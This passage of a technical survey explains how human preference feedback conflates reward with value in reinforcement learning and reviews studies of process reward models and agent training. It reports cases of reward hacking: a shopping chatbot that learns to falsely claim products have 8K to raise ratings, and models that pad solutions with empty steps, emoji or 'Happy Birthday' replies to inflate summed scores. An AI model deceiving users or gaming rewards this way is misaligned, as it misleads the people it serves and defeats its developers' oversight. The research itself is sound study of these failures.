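If several estimates are wrong, the largest error replaces δ. This limit is cautious because it allows for an agent that spends all its time in the state where the person is most mistaken. A tighter version weights each error by the share of discounted time that the trained agent spends in that state. If this share is 1%, the limit of 100 falls to 1. Neither version covers neural networks, in which a mistake about one state can change behaviour in others.

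Dandekar and colleagues then simulated an agent in a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff cells. Regardless of training, the agent took a random action a fixed share of the time. A simulated person compared recorded runs, assuming a share of random actions that could differ from the true share. The table shows the average return after training.

| Share of random actions the person assumed | Actual share 0% | Actual share 10% | Actual share 30% | Actual share 50% |
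|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent with 10% random actions, assuming no random actions worked better. When half of the agent's actions were random, assuming 10% led to a lower return than assuming none, even though 10% was closer to the truth. The results support the claim that assuming a perfect agent can lead to worse results when the agent sometimes acts randomly, but they don't show that a more accurate belief is always better.

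To test whether real people's answers depend on their opinion of the agent, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare pairs of simulated drives. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one saved time, for example by overtaking a slow driver, and the other was more cautious. Before comparing the drives, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither.

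People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about two times in three, leaving ties aside. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and p = 0.847 for the good driving). We therefore can't tell from this study whether the crash made people warier, the good driving reassured them, or both.

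The researchers also filtered the data heavily. After the attention and quality checks left 146 people, they randomly removed eight to make the groups equal, leaving 138. They then counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. Since people rated their confidence after watching the videos, the videos may have affected which answers counted. The crash may also have reminded people that driving is dangerous, whatever they thought of this particular car. However, the researchers also asked what skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the answers from people who had seen the crash as less favourable about the car's safety. This suggests that the videos did change their opinion of the car.

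Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell people about the agent's known limitations, or to show them its current behaviour as training continues. They say the samples should be representative, because a developer who hid the failures could steer people's answers. But people need to predict how the agent will act after training, and clips of a half-trained car could make them too cautious.

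### Forecasts that the agent can influence

What an AI adviser tells people can change what they expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that help people choose products. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If the chatbot says so, the customer may leave disappointed, but if it falsely claims that two of them do, the customer will probably be happy until the television arrives without 8K. A rating at the end of the conversation is partly a forecast of how the purchase will turn out, so training on such ratings can reward the chatbot for making customers optimistic.

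Here, training favours the answers that make people most optimistic, whether or not they are true. This differs from a fixed false belief, such as the belief that a grid wraps around, which may happen to do little harm.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons made by a larger language model acting as the customer. The simulated customer gave feedback either at the end of the conversation or after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. The researchers scored the real outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product was unsuitable. A suitable product scored up to 1, with a higher score the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. The table shows results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

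| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average outcome of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, even though their satisfaction was near the top of the scale.

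Two hundred people then shopped with a chatbot trained in one of these two ways. They rated it from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on feedback before outcomes | Chatbot trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
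| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. The other chatbot's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the real outcome.

A language model gave all the feedback used for training, although the researchers ran a separate study to compare such feedback with people's. The shopping test was also simple, with ten scenarios, prewritten answers from the chatbots, and requirements that a product either met or didn't. The customer's forecast was wrong mainly because the chatbot had lied about facts the customer couldn't see. Hindsight is more useful when nobody can check the advice in advance, but here an evaluator with the product list could have caught the lie without waiting for the outcome.

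Simulated outcomes can be wrong too, but if developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, training doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading the simulator. The remaining errors are mistakes about how the world works, and the chatbot has no incentive to make them worse. This may be why even the chatbot's own, less accurate model was good enough to make the average outcome positive.

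Hindsight also covers only what has happened by the time people give their feedback. Liang and colleagues prove that if people see the next N steps, ignoring everything later changes the difference in score between two courses of events by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

times the range of possible rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, this multiplier is 9 when N is 0, 3.1 when N is 10 and 0.05 when N is 50. A buyer can usually tell within days whether a television was a good choice. Career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, so someone who sees only the first few months would still have to guess most of the outcome.

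## Conflation in reward models for language models

People who compare chatbot answers also look ahead. Someone may prefer a clarifying question to an immediate guess because they expect it to lead to a better answer, and a reward model trained on such choices will include the value of that later answer in the question's score. This does little harm in ordinary chatbot training, because the chatbot can be rewarded for the later answer only once. When developers add up scores over many turns or many steps of reasoning, it can be rewarded more than once. In reasoning, this problem can arise even without human judgement.

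### One answer, one action

Developers usually treat a complete answer as a single action. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model gives the answer one score, and the episode ends. The language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, but every token before the last earns a reward of 0.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to fix their printer. Fixing it has a reward of 1, and each question the user has to answer has a reward of −0.05. An immediate guess works half the time. After one good question, the chatbot's answer works 90% of the time, and further questions don't improve it. A person who judges by bootstrapped return scores the guess at 0.5 and the question at −0.05 + 0.9 = 0.85. A reward model that learns these scores has conflated reward with value, since the question's own reward is −0.05. But a chatbot that maximises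 the score of its next reply will still make the right choice and ask the question. Once the user has replied, an answer scores 0.9 and a second question 0.85, so the chatbot answers.

Knox and colleagues explain why this works by treating the reward model as an advantage function. In the usual account, the score is the reward for one answer, and developers ignore later turns, in effect setting the discount factor to 0. They find no good reason to ignore later turns in systems that hold conversations, such as ChatGPT. If people judge by regret, the score is an optimal advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is the best policy for the whole conversation.

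In the printer example, the question has an advantage of 0 and the guess an advantage of −0.35. These are the bootstrapped returns minus 0.85, the value of the conversation at that point. Both replies follow the same prompt, so regret and bootstrapped return rank them the same way, as they do for clips that start from the same cell.

This account could explain the method's success, but it doesn't show that people who rate chatbots judge by regret. It also assumes that they forecast well, but the shopping experiments showed how a chatbot can learn to make customers too optimistic. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note that most training of language models on human preferences concerns single decisions, where the differences between preference models largely disappear. As far as they knew, few developers were yet training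 on preferences between whole conversations.

### Adding scores over a conversation

Suppose a developer trains the same chatbot on whole conversations and adds up the scores of its replies. If the chatbot asks one question and then answers, it earns 0.85 + 0.9 = 1.75. If it asks ten questions first, it earns 10 × 0.85 + 0.9 = 9.4, even though the user's true return falls from 0.85 to 0.4. With advantages as rewards, the first question would earn 0 and each of the nine needless ones −0.05, so the extra questions would lower the chatbot's total.

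Real comparisons leave the total even less certain. Raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add any number to the scores of all answers to that prompt and fit the raters' choices equally well. The added number is harmless when training covers one answer at a time. In a conversation, though, the chatbot's replies influence which prompts come next, so the chatbot can gain reward by steering towards prompts whose answers happen to have high scores. Learned rewards also have an arbitrary bias towards or against ending a task. Knox and colleagues consider this bias especially important here, because developers rely on human feedback to make language models safe.

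Agents that search the web or edit files may take dozens of turns over one task. For such tasks, developers increasingly have a program check the result instead of relying on learned preferences. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) describes agents whose reward depends only on the final state of a system, such as a database or a file system, and so includes no rater's forecast. But a reward that comes only at the end is sparse, so many developers add scores for individual turns. Much of the evidence on how such scores fail comes from mathematical reasoning, where long solutions pose the same difficulty.

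### Step labels that estimate value

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole. People can label the steps. For PRM800K, a dataset that Hunter Lightman and colleagues published in 2023, human annotators marked whether each step was correct. Human labeling is expensive, especially for problems that need expert annotators.

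In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with an automatic procedure. For each step of a solution, they had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point and compared the final answers with the known correct answer. A step's "soft" label is the share of these completions that reach the correct answer. Its "hard" label is 1 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise.

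If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the soft label is an estimate of value under the model that writes the completions. A process reward model that learns it is a value function under another name. Hard labels look ahead too. If each completion succeeds with probability p, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

$$1 - (1-p)^8,$$

so a step from which only 20% of completions succeed is labelled 1 about 83% of the time. Nobody's opinion about consequences enters these labels. The conflation comes from using them as rewards, and perfectly accurate labels wouldn't prevent it.

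A forecast of success is useful for choosing among finished solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues had a large model write 256 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Choosing the solution with the best step scores gave the right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote.

The step scores that Wang, Li and colleagues trained on hard labels also worked as rewards. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when only an outcome reward model supplied the reward. Rewarding value at each step therefore doesn't always ruin training. But the researchers limited sequences to 512 tokens and used a very low learning rate, which may have left the model little opportunity to exploit the scores.

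### How summed scores reward extra steps

If a model solves a problem half the time, the value at the start is 0.5. In one solution, the first step raises the value to 0.6, the second raises it to 0.8, and a right answer brings it to 1. The table compares this solution with two others in which the model restates the problem ten times after the second step. Restating the problem doesn't change the chance of success, so each restatement also scores 0.8.

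| Solution | Sum of scores | Sum of scores, plus 5 for a right answer | Sum of changes in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, right answer | 2.4 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Ten restatements added, right answer | 10.4 | 15.4 | 0.5 |
| Ten restatements added, wrong answer | 9.4 | 9.4 | −0.5 |

Even with a bonus of 5 for a right answer, the padded wrong solution earns more than the short right one.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a reward for right answers plus the summed scores of a process reward model with automatic hard labels. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. In one published example, its return reached 146.42, which takes well over a hundred steps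 because no step can score above 1. The reward model gave some of the empty steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but adding a step with any positive score still raises the return.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0, which leaves good steps with no reward and poor steps with a negative one. With a threshold of 0.9, the short solution in the example would earn −0.4 and the padded correct one −1.4, before adding any reward for the answer.

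The other remedy, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, and ignores the score of the last step. The short solution then earns (0.6 − 0.8) + 0.8 = 0.6, and so do both padded ones. Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, since shaping would reward the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and Delta deducts it. The total always equals the score of the first step, so extra steps add nothing. Delta can still change which policy is best, because it favours solutions with a high-scoring first step whatever comes later.

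| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% |
| Right answers and an outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Right answers and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Right answers and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Right answers and step scores with both | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because performance got much worse in later passes. Both remedies prevented the collapse, but adding step scores to the reward for right answers then helped little. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, using both remedies changed accuracy by −0.42 to +0.86 points compared with rewarding right answers alone. When the models sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, the gains were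 0.4 to 1.8 points.

### Rewarding the change in score

If the reward for each step is the change in score, a restatement earns 0 and the model gains nothing by padding. The changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, because the scores in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The final score therefore has to be right. If the reward model gave the wrong answer in the example a score of 0.9, the changes would add up to 0.4 instead of −0.5. When the right answer is known, a program can prevent this error by supplying the final score.

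Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that process rewards should measure progress. They reward a step for how much it raises the chance that another model, the prover, will go on to solve the problem. This increase is the step's advantage under the prover, and they add it, with a weight, to the reward for correct answers.

The prover has to differ from the policy being trained, because standard algorithms already compute the policy's own advantages, and using them again would add nothing. A very strong prover doesn't help either, since it can succeed after good and bad steps alike. Suppose one step leaves a 10% chance of success per attempt and another leaves 30%. A prover that makes four attempts, and succeeds if any of them is right, has chances of 34% and 76%, a wider gap than with a single attempt. With 32 attempts the chances are 97% and almost 100%, so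 the gap nearly disappears. When Setlur and colleagues used scores from such provers to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

In reinforcement learning, rewarding progress made models with 2 and 9 billion parameters more than 7 points more accurate than rewarding the outcome alone. Both models needed about a sixth as much training to match the accuracy reached with the outcome reward. The smaller model was the better prover for both. These gains are much larger than those of Gao and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from rewarding progress.

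In other runs, Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's chance of success itself instead of the change in it, which gives a more direct comparison. The policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can solve the problem both before and after this step, so the step has a high value but an advantage of about 0. In one published sample, the policy then answered −2 to a simple algebra question whose correct answer is −12.

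Adding extra steps to raise the total score probably doesn't explain this failure, because their update formula credits each step only with its own score. In theory, scoring steps by value or by advantage would give the same update, since all possible next steps start from the same value. But training tries only a few of these steps at a time, and it reinforces a step that always scores high even if that step makes no progress.

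### Value mistaken for correctness

Automatic labels cause a different problem when developers want to find mistakes. A wrong step can get a high label because a strong model recovers from it, and a correct step on a hard problem can get a low label because a weak model fails after it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that such labels train a value model, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct.

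They trained process reward models on four sets of labels and tested them in two ways. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors, with a maximum of 100. In the other test, the reward model chooses one of eight finished solutions and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

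| Source of the step labels | Solutions labelled | Finding errors (F1) | Right answer chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, from Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Automatic, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, despite being the fewest. On solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake, the model trained on human labels found 38.2% of the errors, while the one trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found 3.8%. The new automatic labels were the best for choosing an answer, as one would expect if they predict success. However, the differences on that test were small, and a majority vote did better than all four, at 66.2%.

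Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only solutions where the automatic labels and a language model agreed on where the error was. In their first test, this removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting model found errors far better than one trained on all the automatic labels. A final model of the same size, trained on more data with this filter, reached an F1 of 73.5.

Developers must also combine the two kinds of score differently. Zhang and colleagues found that, for human labels and a language model's judgements, multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one worked best for ranking solutions. For automatic labels, the last step's score worked best, because each score is already a forecast for the whole solution. Multiplying the scores of the short correct solution in the earlier example gives 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48, which penalises it for having looked uncertain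 at earlier steps.

Setlur and colleagues disagree that training should aim for correct steps, since a policy may need trivial or even wrong steps to find an answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can use each for a different purpose. Judgements of correctness are needed to locate mistakes, but value can be used to train a policy to reach more right answers, provided that training rewards changes in value.

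### Taking the lowest score

Adding up step scores can make training fail even when the scores come from correctness labels. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained their process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K, so its scores didn't estimate value. When they used the summed scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. Thinking steps got the highest scores, and summing them encouraged the model to keep thinking without solving anything. This can happen whenever harmless steps earn positive scores, whatever the labels measure, even though it looks like conflation.

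Cheng and colleagues instead made the return equal to the lowest score in the solution. Adding a step then can't raise the return, and the policy learns most from its worst mistake. The table shows the average score on the same five tests for the best version of the model from each training run.

| Reward used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Program that checks final answers | 48.3 |
| Lowest step score | 49.3 |
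| Lowest step score, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The runs with step scores also took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as the run with checked answers. The combination's lead in the table comes almost entirely from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the others scored 60. Without that test, the three averages are between 45.3 and 46.0.

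The benefit to stability is clearer. When the reward was the lowest step score alone, the language model eventually learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Such replies contain no mathematical error, and the reward model scored each step with no information about whether a solution would follow. Checking the answers to 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this.

Rewarding a checked final answer also has weaknesses. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores. The program began to accept long, repetitive solutions because their final answers were right, and training collapsed within five updates. Shang and colleagues add that automatic checks in mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread answers, and that tests for computer code are always incomplete.

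Using the lowest step score also suits correctness labels better than value labels. The short correct solution in the example has a lowest score of 0.6 only because the problem still looked difficult after the first step. With automatic labels, rewarding the change in score from one step to the next makes more sense.

### Turn-level rewards for agents

Most agent methods from 2026 still use a checked outcome and add information about individual turns. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. After each search or opened page, a fixed copy of the original model estimates the probability of the known right answer, given everything found so far. The method uses no human preferences.

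Let $d_k$ be the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ turns, plus a small constant. It measures how far the agent still is from making the answer predictable. The value and the reward for the next turn are

$$V_k = \ln\frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad V_{k+1} - V_k = \ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

If a search reduces $d$ from 4 to 2, a second search leaves it at 2, and opening a page reduces it to 1, the three turns earn 0.69, 0 and 0.69. The total depends only on the first and last values of $d$, so needless searches don't increase it. Tao and colleagues combine these rewards with a reward for the checked final answer. The answer reward also limits the damage if a page raises the estimate only because it mentions the right answer among many others.

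A search may return only links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore also give each turn a share of the credit for progress over the next few turns. The exact cancellation then no longer holds, because a useless search shortly before a decisive page can receive credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, training raised one model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a larger model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include any improvement the outcome reward alone would have produced.

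*TAMTRL* (2026) multiplies the two signals. It trains a model that reads a long text in parts and updates a memory as it goes. A teacher model scores each update, and the reward is that score if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model therefore gets no reward for promising updates that lead to a wrong answer, but it also gets none for useful updates in a failed attempt, a kind of partial success that Tao and colleagues want to reward.

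Another approach uses value without treating it as reward. *VETTA* (2026) estimates value separately for whole turns and for single tokens, then turns both estimates into advantages before updating the policy. The agent's rewards still come from the environment. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026), by contrast, a version of the policy with access to extra information supplies additional rewards for each token. According to that article, the guarantee behind potential-based shaping holds for a fixed potential. This is a reason to use a fixed model, as Tao and colleagues do.

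Rewarding some agents requires judgements that a program can't make. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a system that uses automatic checks where they are reliable and a language model's judgement elsewhere. The system did significantly better than either kind of reward alone. A language model that judges turns may, like human raters, score each turn partly by what it expects to follow, so adding up its scores carries the same risk as adding up rewards learned from human preferences.

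It is also unclear how much agents need precise turn-level credit. *Coverage, Not Targeting* disputes the common assumption that better targeting is what's missing. It points out that a program that checks for changes in a database or file system can't score turns where the agent only reads or explores. Among the common benchmarks it examined, the one with the most detailed checks covered only about 40% of turns.

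Most evaluations wouldn't answer the question. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that they still measure only whether the agent completes the task. By that measure, an agent that finishes after thirty needless turns does as well as one that finishes without them.

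## Ways to separate reward from value

Since the standard method has no separate term for people's forecasts, the most direct remedy is to add a second function to hold them.

### Fitting reward and value together

Marklund and Van Roy keep the usual comparisons and the usual loss, but fit two functions at once, a reward r̂ and a value V̂. Their model gives the probability that a person chooses one segment over another as

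$$\text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat r(s_t,a_t) + \hat V(s_T) - \sum_{t=0}^{T'-1} \hat r(s'_t,a'_t) - \hat V(s'_{T'})\Big),$$

where the dashes mark the second segment. Training adjusts both functions to make people's answers as probable as possible. The developer then discards V̂ and trains the agent on r̂ alone. V̂ doesn't have to be a good forecast, since its job is to describe what people expect.

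Learning separate reward and value functions might still attribute part of one to the other. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this doesn't happen if people satisfy two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses what the person wants in the long run, including when the future is uncertain. The second is that the person judges a clip by imagining how it would continue. The person can be wrong about how the agent will act and how the world works, but must imagine the same behaviour and the same world for every clip. The effect of where the clip ended must also eventually wear off in that imagined future.

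They prove in their Alignment Theorem that some pair of functions r and V explains all of the person's choices between clips, and that in every such pair, r ranks long-run futures as the person would. Mistaken forecasts affect r only by changing the average reward per step that the person imagines, and this shifts the reward for every state and action by the same amount. The shift is harmless in a task that never ends. But if a robot can switch itself off, the developer has to treat "off" as a state with its own reward, or the shift could again determine whether the robot finishes.

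The second axiom is hard to satisfy because people's forecasts may depend on the whole clip, whereas V̂ depends only on its last state. Someone who watches a robot fumble may expect it to keep fumbling, but would be more hopeful if a skilful robot had reached the same position. The people who watched a simulated car crash before judging other drives may have reacted this way. Marklund and Van Roy suggest a model of people who revise their beliefs as they watch, but leave it to future work.

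### Which comparisons separate the two

The theorem assumes unlimited choices between all kinds of clips, but some kinds give no information about how to divide a clip's score between reward and value. In the four-cell corridor, each step outside the goal has a reward of −1, and the values are −3, −2, −1 and 0. When one clip shows the robot moving right from cell 1 and the other shows it moving left from the same cell, r̂(1) appears in both scores and cancels if rewards depend only on the cell. The choices then determine only that V̂(2) is 2 higher than V̂(0). The standard method learned this gap as a difference in reward. The joint model assigns it to value, but these choices still give it no information about the reward.

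When both clips end in the same state, the value of that state cancels instead. Suppose that in one clip the robot waits in cell 1 and then moves to cell 2, and in the other it goes from cell 0 through cell 1 to cell 2. The scores differ only by r̂(1) − r̂(0). A person who judges by bootstrapped return has no preference, so the learner can infer that the two cells have the same reward. Comparing clips of different lengths that end in the same state also determines the constant that comparisons between equally long clips cannot determine.

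The standard method would also handle these pairs correctly, because its credit for the last state cancels in the same way. A developer can therefore reduce conflation without changing the model, by choosing pairs of clips that end in the same state. If people also adjust for where a clip starts, as the delivery workers partly did, the two clips need to start in the same state too.

Pairs of segments with the same start, end and length can also test whether a reward model has learned the value function. Suppose that in one segment the robot waits twice in cell 1 and then moves to cell 2, and in the other it steps left to cell 0, steps back and then moves to cell 2. Partial return, segment regret and bootstrapped return all predict that people will have no preference. A reward model that has learned the value function predicts that they will prefer waiting 73% of the time, because it assigns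 a higher reward to cell 1 than to cell 0. Ordinary held-out comparisons can miss this error, but a few dozen pairs of this kind would probably expose it.

Pairs of trajectories that end in exactly the same state are hard to find in complex environments, but a developer can sometimes create them. For example, two sessions with a coding agent might end with identical files, even though the agent asked the user twelve questions in one session and none in the other. The user's comparison of the two sessions shows how much they dislike the questions themselves. But such pairs can't show how good it is to have a half-finished program, because both sessions would end with the same one.

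The joint model also copes surprisingly well with people who partly adjust for the starting state. The delivery workers' answers gave a weight of −0.53 to the value of the first state and 0.94 to the value of the last. If r̂ can depend on both ends of a move, the joint model can fit these weights exactly with

$$\hat r = r + 0.53\,\big[V(s') - V(s)\big], \qquad \hat V = 0.41\,V.$$

The extra reward is potential-based shaping, so delivering is still the best policy. The standard method, by contrast, would also add the remaining 0.41V(s′) to the reward.

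### The test on a grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested the joint model on the two simulated people from the five-by-five grid, one of whom believes the grid wraps around. The people compared short random walks that began in random cells. The researchers removed every pair of walks that ended in the same cell to make the problem harder. They then fitted a table of rewards and values to each person's choices.

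They rescaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and measured its root-mean-square error. The error fell to 0.1 after about 15,000 comparisons. The method recovered the same reward from both people, even though their beliefs led them to make different choices.

When the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 and 8, learning became much slower. This follows from the logistic formula. If two clips have equal values, a difference of 1 in reward raises the chance of choosing the clip with more reward from 50% to 73%. If that clip already leads by 4 because of its value, the same difference raises the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and measuring the reward difference equally well takes about 14 times as many answers. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same cell, especially when the values were large.

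Labelling 15,000 comparisons at the Atari labellers' rate would take 20 hours, a lot for a grid with 25 cells. A neural network might need fewer comparisons because it can generalise between similar states, but the test used only tables and simulated people who followed the assumed formula exactly. Marklund and Van Roy expect forecasts to matter most in complex tasks with delayed consequences, but values in those tasks are often much larger than rewards, so the method is likely to need the most data there.

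### When the learner assumes the wrong thing

A developer rarely knows how people make choices, so Marklund and Van Roy examined all nine combinations of how people choose and how the learner assumes they choose. The table shows whether the learner, given unlimited data, ends up with a reward that matches what people want. "Correct beliefs" means that people know how actions change the environment, which the learner is also assumed to know.

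| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes segment regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Segment regret | Only with correct beliefs | Only with correct beliefs | Only with correct beliefs |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return learner does at least as well as the others in every row because it can reproduce their results. It can set V̂ to zero everywhere if people ignore the future or judge by regret. In the regret case, it then learns the advantage as the reward, so it hasn't separated reward from value. The policies that are optimal under an exact advantage are still the right ones, as long as people's beliefs are correct.

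Assuming that people's preferences reflect regret can be harmful when people don't look ahead. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, an agent can be in a good state or a bad one. Staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward, leaving it gives zero, and every action in the bad state gives −1. A person who judges single moves by partial return slightly prefers leaving the good state. The learner takes the preferred move to be the best one, so its agent leaves and then receives −1 at every step. Few people would be this short-sighted on their own, but a developer who tells them to judge only what happens in the clip is asking them to ignore what follows.

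The table covers only unlimited data. The bootstrapped return learner has more to estimate than the partial return learner, so with a few hundred comparisons the simpler model could do better despite its bias. Marklund and Van Roy didn't test this.

### Learning a reward from regret

If people judge by segment regret, a developer can look for the reward function whose regrets best predict their answers. But regret depends on optimal values, which depend on the reward function the developer is still trying to find. Each time training adjusts r̂, the best policy may change, and the learner would have to solve the task again to compute the new regrets.

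In 2022, Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance. For each policy, they estimated its successor features, which are the total amounts of each rewarded feature it would accumulate from every state. Suppose one delivery route takes 12 moves and another takes 15 moves but collects 2 coins. If each move earns −1, each coin 1 and arrival 50, the routes are worth 38 and 37. If training raises the reward for a coin to 2, they are worth 38 and 39. The learner can recalculate both values with simple arithmetic and use the higher one as its estimate of the optimal value.

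The estimate can never exceed the true optimal value, and it is too low if the collection lacks a good policy. The method also needs a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as the six in the delivery game. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that suitable policies and features would be hard to choose in complex tasks. Training also ran more slowly than with partial return, and it was so unstable that they kept the reward function from the point with the lowest loss.

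In return, the method needs fewer answers. Knox and colleagues also ran simulations in 100 random versions of the game, where each learner received answers generated by the preference model it assumed. The regret learner produced near-optimal driving more often at every amount of data tested. Both learners assumed the right model, so the advantage must come from the answers themselves. A judgement about whether a move was good contains information about the whole task, while a judgement based on partial return covers only a few steps.

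This is also the method's main weakness, because a mistaken judgement can lead the learner to the wrong goal, as in the wrap-around example.

### Learning a policy without a reward

Another option is to learn the advantages and always take the action with the highest one. When people judge by regret, Knox and colleagues recommend this over using the learned advantages as rewards, because positive loops and arbitrary constants don't matter when actions are chosen this way.

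The highest-scoring action can be hard to find. A chatbot has an enormous number of possible replies, so developers still need search or training to find a good one. Without a reward function, the agent also can't learn from experience that an action has better long-term results than people expected.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go a step further and train the policy itself on people's comparisons. They start from a version of reinforcement learning that also pays the agent for keeping its choices random, with a weight α on this bonus. In this version, the best policy π* satisfies

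$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a\mid s).$$

They substitute the second expression into the regret account of people's choices. The probability of preferring one segment, marked +, to another, marked −, becomes

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big).$$

Training adjusts π until it predicts people's answers, and the fitted π is the policy to use. For example, if α is 1, a robot can only move left or right, and people prefer moving right 88% of the time, then the fitted policy moves right with probability 0.88. Because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, training can't add an arbitrary constant to all the advantages. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers from people who judge by regret, this method recovers the best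 policy.

They tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The policies worked from camera images and had first learned to imitate recorded behaviour. Training on comparisons then matched earlier methods that learn a reward and use reinforcement learning, while running 1.6 times faster and using a quarter as many parameters. With denser comparisons, it outperformed them on five of the six tasks. MetaWorld is much more realistic than a grid, but these tests don't show how the method copes with people's mistaken forecasts. Researchers still build on the method, for example in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

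With limited data, many policies can fit people's answers equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore also describe versions of their method that discourage such actions.

The method can also go wrong if people judge by bootstrapped return. In the corridor, they usually prefer a move right from cell 2 to the same move from cell 0, although both are the best available. To fit these preferences, training has to make the policy less likely to move right from cell 0, so the robot moves toward the goal less reliably when it is far away. Comparing only clips that start in the same state prevents this.

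### Changing how people answer

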